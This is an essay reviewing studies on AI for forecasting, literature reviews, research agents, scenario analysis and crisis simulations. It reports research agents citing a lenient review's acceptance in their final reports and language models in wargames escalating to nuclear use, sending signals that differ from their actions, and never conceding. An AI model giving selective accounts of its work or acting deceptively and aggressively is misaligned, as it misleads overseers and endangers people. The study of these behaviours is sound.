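Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. They added forecasts from four open models made by OpenAI and Meta, which could not search the web. A program learned the weights from questions that had resolved earlier and adjusted them for each source as that source's record grew. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. The combination scored 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).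 The models therefore improved the existing forecasts despite being clearly worse on their own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise reports that combining a stronger system with the market consensus beat the consensus alone.

The models contributed most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in those with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The higher weight in small groups is encouraging for a strategist who has no market on their question and only a couple of colleagues' opinions.

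But the method needs 150 resolved questions before it starts combining forecasts, and a strategist whose questions resolve in the 2030s won't have that record. The study also combined models only with markets, crowds and statistical formulas, not with a single researcher. Its models forecast past events, so some answers may have leaked to them. On 1,173 later questions the gain was about the same size, but its interval included zero.

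When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast first, it could add only about half as much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an earlier study in which seeing the human median made models' forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate. The two findings are compatible, because a model that moves towards the human forecast becomes more accurate but has less new to offer. Someone who wants a model's independent opinion should ask for it before revealing their own estimate.

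The same paper describes an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, while the people's answers varied more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the others know.

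### What people do with the model's answer

These combinations were mostly arithmetic, but a strategist reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study of this kind of use with 77 adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions, with or without a model, and each entered their own forecasts. Ming later sorted the 42 who had a model by how they had used it.

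| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.046 to 0.071 |

Only the nine who argued with the model did better than the models alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Across all 42, I calculate an average of about 0.136, which is barely better than people without a model and far worse than any of the models.

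These groups are tiny, and Ming presents the results as preliminary. The nine successful people also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well however they used the model. It is puzzling that people who mostly adopted a model's answer had larger errors than even the weakest model, since they should have scored about as well as the model they used. Ming also writes that the best group "matched or exceeded" the market, but the market's score of 0.035 was slightly better than theirs. I wouldn't rely on the numbers, but using a model only to confirm a guess is a bad idea regardless, because it gives the model little chance to change the answer.

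Business researchers have studied tasks closer to a strategist's work. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, summarises two of their experiments. Kanis and colleagues found that people with a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. Sen and colleagues compared how people and models match business problems with analogies. Models missed far fewer valid analogies than people did, but they also proposed many false ones, which people rarely did.

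The second result suggests a way to divide the work. A model could list every past agreement that resembles an AI treaty, and a person who knows the history could throw out the bad matches. The person would be a filter, the role Csaszar and colleagues warn about, but here the person is better than the model at filtering.

### Superforecasters with AI, or AI with supervisors

Good Judgment has consistently argued that the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, treats the usefulness of AI forecasters as settled and examines how much human supervision they still need. Both would keep a person involved for now, and each has a business interest in the view it takes.

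They may differ more about how long that will last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess. By their account, people could still contribute alongside chess machines from about 1994 to 2004, but after that the machines were much stronger. If forecasting follows the same course, experiments with old models will overstate what people can add to new ones.

No experiment described here compared superforecasters using AI with the same AI alone. The Metaculus matches come closest, because the Pros may use AI tools. Their lead over the bots in summer 2026 was only 0.26 points a question, which suggests that skilled people with AI are no longer much more accurate than bots on short-term questions. But Metaculus doesn't control how much the Pros use AI, and it compares them with a team of bots. A forecasting company could test this more directly by recording its system's forecast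 before and after a superforecaster edits it, then scoring both versions.

Telling the Future lists faults in AI agents that a supervisor might catch: they can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, can be too confident in their reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. The author expects web page access to be easy to fix and the other faults to be harder, though he notes that people share those harder faults.

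He also thinks using forecasts well may be the harder problem, because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* mentions a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A more accurate forecast of a treaty's chances could similarly leave a funder with a worse plan.

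### Time saved

None of these experiments measured how long research takes with and without a model, and none concerned AI strategy. The claim in Telling the Future that a model does a week's work in half an hour is one forecaster's estimate and leaves out the time a person needs to check the result.

Checking a model's work could take up much of the time it saves. Suppose a review takes 40 hours by hand, and a model produces one in half an hour that takes eight hours to check. The strategist saves 79% of the time. If one review in five is so poor that the strategist has to start again by hand, the average saving falls to 59%. If checking means rereading every source, there may be no saving.

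A proper trial would randomly assign similar strategy questions to researchers with and without a model, and log all their hours, including time spent on corrections. Graders who didn't know which reports were written with a model would compare their quality. The organisers should also ask the researchers how much time they thought they had saved, because someone who forgets the time spent checking the model's output could report a large saving that the log doesn't show.

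## Literature synthesis and research reports by AI agents

How much time a model saves on a literature review depends on how many mistakes it makes and how hard they are to find. A review can draw on a hundred sources, and a mistake near the start can affect everything after it. Most of the evidence comes from systematic reviews in medicine, where researchers set rules for which studies count, search for every study that qualifies, and take the same data from each. Strategy researchers rarely have such clear rules or uniform sources, so models will probably do worse on strategy than on medicine.

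### How errors carry forward

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report citing them, over many steps. The table shows how such an agent might review inspectors' track record in looking for secret weapons sites, as background for a question about hidden data centres.

| Step | What the agent does | What a mistake leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Writes queries, reads the results, writes better queries | A missed paper is absent from every later step |
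| Screening | Compares each title and abstract with the inclusion rules | A relevant paper disappears, or an irrelevant one takes up time |
| Extraction | Copies facts into a table, such as years until detection | A wrong number distorts every average that uses it |
| Weighing | Judges how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent | Five repetitions of one estimate count as five findings |
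| Writing | Drafts the results and what they mean | The discussion explains a result that isn't there |
| Citation | Attaches a source to each claim | Readers can't trace the error |

Screening is the easiest step to measure. Suppose the search returns 2,000 papers, 100 of them relevant. A model that keeps 95% of the relevant papers (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity) keeps 95 relevant papers and 190 irrelevant ones, and misses 5 relevant ones. The strategist now has 285 papers to check instead of 2,000, and two thirds of those 285 are irrelevant.

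The 190 false inclusions take time to review, but the strategist will notice them. The 5 missing papers are harder to find because they are among 1,715 rejected ones. Even a random check of 200 rejected papers would find any of the five less than half the time. The 95% also applies only to papers the search found. If the search found 80% of the relevant literature, the finished review would contain 76% of it.

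### Tests against human reviewers

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reports the largest test, which compared graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, a system that screens papers, extracts data and assesses each study's risk of bias.

| Measure | Material | otto-SR | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening sensitivity | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
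| Screening specificity | The same | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

For screening, the correct answers were the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full papers. For extraction, blinded adjudicators first checked the original reviews' data. The people in the comparison missed nearly a fifth of the relevant papers, so a strategist who screens by hand may also miss some.

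At 93.1% accuracy, otto-SR would still make many errors in a long table. If errors are independent, it would get all ten numbers in a set right about 49% of the time, compared with about 10% for the human researchers.

The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds a more realistic trial. Starting from 146,276 citations, the system redid and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. The new data made two results statistically significant and another no longer significant. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. Two people also checked the discrepancies before the final analysis, so the results partly reflect their work.

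Smaller tests give more mixed results. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the screening for two published reviews on liver disease, and the model kept 93% and 86% of the relevant papers. The confidence intervals imply that there were only about 14 and 22 relevant papers, of which the model missed one and three. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews, two models kept 90% to 100% of the relevant papers and a third kept 77% to 89%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two versions of Meta's Llama, run locally, which kept only 67.5% and 80%, so people stayed in charge of exclusions.

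The choice of model and prompt clearly matters, but these studies provide little evidence about the best current systems. According to UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia, otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, and none of the smaller tests included a leading model of 2026. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most evaluations of extraction use a single model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several let models grade their own output. A strategist would do better to test a model on about 50 papers they have already classified than to rely on a published figure.

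### How long a review takes

*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that 195 medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks to complete and publish. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports that reviews of animal studies took a median of 11.5 months from start to submission. The reviewers had expected 6.8 months.

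When first announced, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* said that otto-SR redid 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that it equated to about 12 work-years. The revised abstract drops this claim. The estimate of 12 work-years seems to treat the year that a review usually takes as a year of full-time work, although some of that year is probably spent waiting. People can also finish a review in much less than a year without language models. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) describes a review finished in two weeks, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

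Zou and colleagues report that the model screened their two sets of papers in 3 hours and 2 hours, at a cost of $82.50 and $38.40. They estimate manual screening at 62 and 30 hours, based on three and a half to four minutes per paper, but those totals add up only if the human screeners also read every duplicate record. Without the duplicates, which software can remove, I get about 41 and 24 hours. Zou and colleagues also don't include the time people spent judging the papers that the model kept or found unclear. The saving is still large, but it applies to one step of the review.

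### From a wrong number to a wrong discussion

Zou and colleagues also had a model write the reviews. They gave it the relevant papers and produced ten drafts on each topic. Another model scored the drafts against PRISMA, the standard checklist of what a systematic review should report. A human reviewer checked ten of the drafts and gave similar scores.

| Part of the draft | Carvedilol, a heart drug, in liver disease | Blood thinners for liver clots |
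| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 91% | 91% |
| Methods | 74% | 80% |
| Results | 68% | 75% |
| Discussion | 52% | 65% |

The drafts gave wrong sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes, and sometimes contained findings that no paper had reported. The model then interpreted these false results in the discussion sections. Extracting the tables and figures separately beforehand didn't help. The model ran on a secure university platform, and Zou and colleagues note that leading public models might perform differently.

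A strategist's draft could fail in the same way. If an agent records that inspectors took two years to find a secret site when they actually took twelve, it may write a sensible paragraph about the strength of inspections based on the wrong number. The strategist can catch this error most easily before the agent starts writing, by comparing each row of the extracted table with its source. Checking a finished report requires working back from its conclusions to the numbers behind them.

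### Research on the open web

Medical reviewers search a few well-organised databases, but most research agents use the open web. FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 89 web research tasks, about 40% of them taken from the company's work for clients. Agents search a stored copy of the relevant web pages, so the correct answers don't change as the web does.

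In one type of task, the agent has to find a number, such as how many medical devices of a certain class American regulators have recalled. The web has many plausible numbers that are out of date or use a slightly different definition. In another, the agent estimates the probability that a claim is true, such as that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search. It has to judge whether sources agree because they reached the same answer independently or because they are repeating one another.

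Errors compound when an answer needs several numbers. An agent that finds each number correctly 90% of the time will get all five inputs to a calculation right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Bosse and colleagues make this point, although they mistakenly raise the failure rate instead of the success rate to that power. They recommend looking for a method that needs fewer numbers.

By June 2026, FutureSearch had expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is the maximum.

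| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.553 | $0.53 | 183 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.540 | $0.36 | 231 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 0.502 | $0.35 | 121 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 0.498 | $0.10 | 96 seconds |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.452 | $0.12 | 173 seconds |

Progress since o3, a leading model of early 2025, has been modest, and Opus 4.8 scores below the older Opus 4.6. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either, since GPT-5 scores 0.496 at low effort and 0.481 at high effort. But the agents worked for only a few minutes on prompts of a few sentences, so the scores reflect what a casual user can expect. A strategist who gives detailed instructions and more time may get better results. The June table omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

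Products sold for research aren't necessarily better at it than general chatbots. *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard* (Bosse, 2025) reports that ordinary ChatGPT with o3 beat every dedicated research product tested on the first version of the benchmark, including OpenAI's Deep Research.

Agents often search too narrowly. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark LiveDRBench and worked out the smallest set of searches that would answer each of its questions. Agents covered only about half of that set. The best system, from OpenAI, scored 0.55 on a measure that combines the share of its claims that were right with the share of the right claims that it found. A strategist can partly make up for this by writing the list of searches themselves, or by asking several agents for lists and merging them before any agent starts reading.

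### Citations

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the claim, or because it supports the claim by repeating someone else's mistake. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a different benchmark with almost the same name, measures whether the cited page supports the statement. The table below gives its results for three products of early 2025. I estimated the last column from the other two.

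| Product | Citations that support the statement | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | About 3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 111 | About 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | About 12 |

Perplexity's product was the most accurate but gave the fewest sources. Gemini's gave the largest number of useful citations and also the largest number of bad ones. A reader with time to check every link might prefer Gemini's report, but otherwise Perplexity's is the better choice. All three companies have since released newer models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current products get citations wrong.

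Even a perfect score would not rule out the third failure, because a blog post that repeats a false statistic does support a sentence containing that statistic. To catch the mistake, the agent has to trace the claim back to the paper or dataset where it began. Bosse and colleagues include this as a separate type of task. It is hard to know when to stop, because a page that looks like the origin may be quoting another.

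### Two unpublished research questions

Strategists often want more than a summary of existing work. The best test of whether agents can answer an open research question comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how language models take on personas and how developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up.

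An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its two papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews also impressed the original authors, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

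The agents had trouble deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and wrote papers about the negative findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Neither agent hid a bad result, and both gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

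The agents could send drafts to another copy of the model and to outside reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds, the model's own reviews never recommended acceptance. They identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among many small complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats. When one lenient outside tool recommended accepting an early draft, both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

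Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, so they can't estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who predict a ceiling on AI forecasting, co-wrote the study, as did the three reviewers it names. Still, both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

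Other evaluations have been more favorable to AI. Kirgis and colleagues list an AI-written paper that passed review at a conference workshop in 2025 and another, prepared with human help, that a main conference accepted. However, reviewers are unreliable, and easier to fool than authors who have spent months on a question. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that succeed.

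The study supports using an agent to survey the literature and propose approaches in strategy research, but it is evidence against letting the agent choose among them unsupervised. Strategy projects also involve much less engineering than AI research, so the agents' skill at engineering would save a strategist less time.

### Forum posts, repeated claims and missing criteria

Much of the literature on AI strategy consists of forum posts, blog essays and reports from small organisations. This literature is harder to screen than medical trials. A medical reviewer can usually tell from the abstract whether a study tested a given drug on a given group of patients. Most of the papers that Zou and colleagues' model missed had abstracts that described the methods or patients unclearly. Many forum posts have no abstract, and a post about nuclear inspections may be relevant to AI treaties without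 mentioning AI.

The text may also change after publication. An agent working from an early copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's article on the Brier Index, for example, would repeat the claim about proper scoring that its authors later withdrew. Other objections appear only in the comments, which an agent may not open.

The most serious problem in weighing the evidence is probably that sources repeat one another. If six posts repeated 80,000 Hours' estimate of the size of the field without mentioning that it was a guess, an agent could cite seven sources for it, and every citation would pass a check that the cited page supports the claim. The strategist can ask the agent to record where each source got its information and group sources that share an origin. Each group then counts as one source, so a post with its own survey would be counted separately from the six that rely on the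 guess.

Tracing origins works for facts and estimates, but less well for arguments. Ten authors who all think that a treaty would fail because governments cheat may have read the same essay or each reached that view independently. Even then, their agreement doesn't make the argument sound.

### Grading an argument without an answer key

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives several reasons why understanding the world may be harder to automate than building technology. Engineers get quick feedback from experiments, can often use precise mathematical models, and can divide their work into specialised parts. Policy and strategy draw on messy information from many fields, and political bias is harder to keep out. The essay mentions exceptions, but AI treaties fit this description well.

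Liptay and colleagues organised an expert review of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, which is the closest existing test of strategic judgement. The experts knew what had happened and could compare the agent's reasoning with that of a more accurate system. Looking at a question from other points of view was prominent in 20% of that system's written rationales and 5% of the Opus agent's. But a reader judging an argument about whether a pause on AI would backfire has no known outcome and no proven better answer to compare it with.

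Forethought proposes experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth in areas where they can't easily check it. Researchers could, for example, choose questions with known answers that the participants don't know, let an AI argue for a true or a false answer, and see which procedures help people tell which answers are true. This would show whether a method of argument tends to work on questions with known answers, but the most important strategic questions don't have known answers yet.

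Another of its proposals is to train models on feedback from experts, including AI strategy researchers. But a model trained this way learns what the experts find convincing. If most of them overlook the same consideration, the model will too, and its agreement with them will look like a sign of quality.

Kirgis and colleagues' method could also be used for strategy research. An organisation with an unpublished memo on treaty verification could give an agent the same question and have the memo's author grade the result. The author is likely to favour their own conclusion, so it would be better to also have other experts grade both memos without knowing which one the agent wrote. Their grades would measure expert opinion rather than truth, but a funder who relies on expert memos today has no better standard.

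Models may be more useful as critics than as authors, because a strategist can read an objection and decide whether it holds. The NeurIPS experiment gives some support for this, since the AI reviews found many of the real flaws. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers could recognise good work. Including the human authors' own papers among the drafts would have tested that.

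An organisation can run a similar check on its own critic for a few dollars. It could take several old memos that have held up well and insert one serious flaw into half of them, such as a misread source or a conclusion that doesn't follow. It could then ask the model to name the most important problem in each memo. If the model finds the planted flaws and reports nothing serious in the other memos, its criticism is worth taking seriously. Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than a consideration that nobody on the staff has thought of, so a good result would be an upper limit on how well the critic can be expected to do in practice.

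## Rapid scenario analysis and simulated crises

Strategists have long used scenarios to find considerations that nobody on their staff has thought of. A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, such as a story in which an AI treaty collapses after inspectors miss a data centre. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen. Forethought distinguishes asking what will probably happen from asking what might happen and what would drive the different outcomes. A scenario with a 2% chance of happening can still be useful if it reveals a danger that is easy to prepare for.

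Each scenario in a set should be internally consistent. If China loses access to foreign chips in 2027 and trains the world's largest model in 2028, the scenario should include where the chips came from. The set should also cover different outcomes, because four scenarios that all end in a lasting treaty don't help anyone prepare for a treaty that fails. Some scenarios should contain surprising developments that still seem plausible after checking. For example, a model might write a scenario in which a treaty fails because its inspectors hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. If a historian of arms control or banking supervision can point to similar cases, the idea is worth keeping.

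The think tank CFG, which has written its own scenarios about advanced AI, contrasts sets of scenarios with Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", a single long story from 2021. Nardo reviewed this story, and a strategist who had prepared only for it would have been ready for the technology but not the politics.

### Scenarios from chosen drivers

Scenario analysis usually starts with a list of drivers, the forces that could push events in different directions. A team picks two that are important and hard to predict, then writes a story for each combination of their outcomes. For an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI, the two drivers might be the pace of AI progress and the quality of inspections.

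| | Inspectors find hidden data centres within months | Inspectors miss them for years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances quickly | Cheating comes to light, but the cheater is already ahead | Each government suspects the other and races in secret |
| AI advances slowly | The treaty survives its first violation | The treaty holds on paper, but nobody knows whether it works |

The team then checks each story for contradictions, lists early signs that it is coming true, and tests possible policies against all four. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to speed up this process with AI.

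Language models can draft the four stories in minutes, so the main question is how much of the earlier work to give them. The OECD's public-sector innovation unit, OPSI, had people do the analysis and used a model only to turn their notes into readable scenarios. It called the result "fast-food foresight" and warned readers not to expect gourmet quality. This division seems sensible, because the choice of drivers determines what the stories can be about. For example, the drivers in the table above don't include a change of government, so no story can centre on one unless the writer adds it.

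### Model-written risks and experts' risks

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared models' and people's answers in the Futures Wheel, an exercise that involves starting with one change and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They used four AI products as the starting changes: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that connects people seeking to end their lives with providers of assisted dying.

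For each product, six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, each given a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, separately generated three rounds of consequences. Models then picked out the risks and removed duplicates. The researchers ran the whole process 30 times per product. In an earlier pilot without the assigned attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks and hardly any were benefits.

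Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople also did the exercise individually, 36 of them with optional AI help. One panel of 170 experts rated the risks the models identified, and another of 120 rated those from people. Neither panel knew where the risks came from. They mainly judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could spread widely through society.

For each product, the raters judged 84% to 100% of the models' risks to be systemic. The share for the people's lists was 12% to 63%, except for one list of only seven risks, which were all systemic. People with AI help wrote about as many risks as the models did, but fewer of theirs were systemic. Some of the gap may come from the models' instructions, which asked for systemic consequences in the last round and defined the term. The raters thought the people's risks were more likely to happen and more severe than the models'.

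Seven specialists, the "domain leaders" in Fröhling and colleagues' study, looked at the lists more closely. They accepted only about 75% of the models' risks as systemic, compared with 93% for the larger panel. They rejected some risks because the product could not plausibly cause them, and others, such as data breaches, because they apply to any AI product. They also added 19 risks the models had missed. One was that a child might tell a toy about abuse and the report would never reach a school or the police.

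This supports strategists using a model to draft a broad list of risks, then having specialists cut it and add to it. It doesn't show that the models identified more of the risks that will materialise, since nobody yet knows which ones will.

### How alike the scenarios are

More runs of the same model soon stop producing new ideas. In this study, new risks levelled off after about 20 runs. The researchers also compared how the runs divided their risks among six categories, such as social, legal and economic, and found an average similarity above 0.95, where 1 means an identical mix. This shows only that the mix was stable, because two runs could list completely different social risks and still score as alike.

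The researchers' list for the chatbot contains 21 supposedly unique risks, but at least three describe worsening mental health that burdens health services.

Switching models doesn't necessarily broaden the range of consequences. In a trial of GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, all three produced mostly social consequences and almost no environmental ones. Specialists had to add risks such as electronic waste from AI toys.

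A strategist can roughly estimate how many risks two models have missed by counting how many appear on both models' lists. Suppose each model lists 30 risks, and 20 appear on both lists, so the models have found 40 different risks. A formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45, which means the models have missed about five. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent. If both models tend to overlook environmental risks, the formula gives too low a total, and the lists are less complete than they seem.

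### A tree with three branch points

Driver-based stories usually come without probabilities. To add them, a model can build a branching tree. Starting from the present, it lists possible next events, worded so that exactly one must happen. It gives each event a probability, assuming everything earlier on the path has happened, then does the same for the next step. A program multiplies the probabilities along each path.

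Here is an invented tree for the US–China agreement:

1. Do both governments agree in principle to limit AI training by the end of 2028? (50%)
2. If they do, do they sign a treaty with inspections by the end of 2030? (30%)
3. If they sign, does the treaty still hold two years later? (60%)

The chance of a lasting treaty is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 9%. The table shows how the results change if the true probability at every branch is ten percentage points lower or higher.

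| End state | Original estimate | Each branch 10 points lower | Each branch 10 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement in principle | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Agreement in principle, no treaty | 35% | 32% | 36% |
| Treaty signed, then fails | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Treaty signed and holds | 9% | 4% | 17% |

An error of ten points is modest, since FutureSearch's system and Claude Code differed by up to 17 points when they forecast the same grant outcomes. Yet the highest estimate for a lasting treaty is about four times the lowest.

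Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If three estimates are each ten points too high or too low, there are eight possible combinations, and the six with errors in both directions give a final probability between about 6% and 12%. But if one model makes all the estimates, its errors may well be in the same direction. For example, a model that overestimates how willing governments are to cooperate could do so at every branch. Models also appear to be worse at conditional forecasts like these than at ordinary ones.

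A strategist can still use the tree to decide which estimate to check first. Raising only the second probability, that the governments would sign, by ten percentage points increases the final probability from 9% to 12%, while the same change to the first or third raises it to about 11%. If all three estimates are equally uncertain, research on the second is the most useful.

A tree also leaves out any path that its author didn't think of. For example, the two governments might skip the agreement in principle and sign a treaty within weeks of a frightening accident. If the futures without an agreement in principle had a 4% chance of leading to a lasting treaty, the total would rise from 9% to 11%. Long trees are especially prone to this error, because each step that the author wrongly treats as necessary lowers the final estimate.

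### Models as players in a crisis

Crisis games let events develop from the players' decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action didn't have to match.
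4. The simulation carried out both actions at once. Occasionally it replaced one with a more aggressive action to represent an accident, and only the player responsible knew that it was unintended.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. The table shows how often its actions reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
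| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme action worse.

The models seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, while Claude won all six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of different crisis stories, so the stories may explain some of the change.

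As in the Nigerian strike forecast, a model could notice the crucial fact and not use it. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. Gemini still predicted only another threat, and GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out nuclear war.

For work on treaties, the most important result is that the models never made a concession in 329 turns, although eight of their 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but went no further than returning to the starting position. Real leaders do make concessions, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Simulated treaty disputes between models like Payne's would probably end in negotiated settlements too rarely, however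 many times a researcher ran them.

### Comparisons with people and earlier models

Earlier models were aggressive too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each ran eight simulated countries through a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated early, and none had de-escalated by the end. Payne's models were newer and wrote elaborate accounts of their opponents' thinking, but they were no more likely to concede.

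Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and that they failed to allow for differences between opponents. Payne's own games had no human players, so they can't show whether newer models behave more like people.

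Framing also affects whether a model will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. When the researchers asked directly about using them, several models refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. But a launch automatically wins the game, so a model that launches may just be playing well. A model's moves in the game are therefore weak evidence of what it would advise a government to do, or of what a government would do.

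In the same experiment, every model faces the same history up to the tenth round and only the language of the prompt varies, so earlier choices can't explain a difference in the final decision. Payne could copy this design to test the effect of deadlines, by stopping a game partway through and continuing it both with and without a deadline.

Language models might reduce some of the faults of tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an emergency together. Policymakers who worked on *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, complained that such exercises treat the public as "a kind of blank human" and make it hard to follow what different groups are doing at the same time. The study concludes that language model simulations can help if their designers adapt them to how an institution works, and that they suit some policy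 areas better than others.

None of these studies is about an AI crisis, such as a laboratory losing control of a model. A simulation of one would be harder to check than a simulated evacuation, because there have been few real AI crises to compare it with. The organisers of a tabletop exercise on AI could at least compare model players with people, by recording each official's decisions, giving a model the same role and information at the same point, and checking whether its choices fall within the officials' range. If no model concedes where a third of the officials do, the organisers will know not to trust simulated endings that depend on whether a player concedes.

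### What foresight experts use AI for

The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two thirds of them used AI in mid-2025. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios, and 60% to scan for early signs of change.

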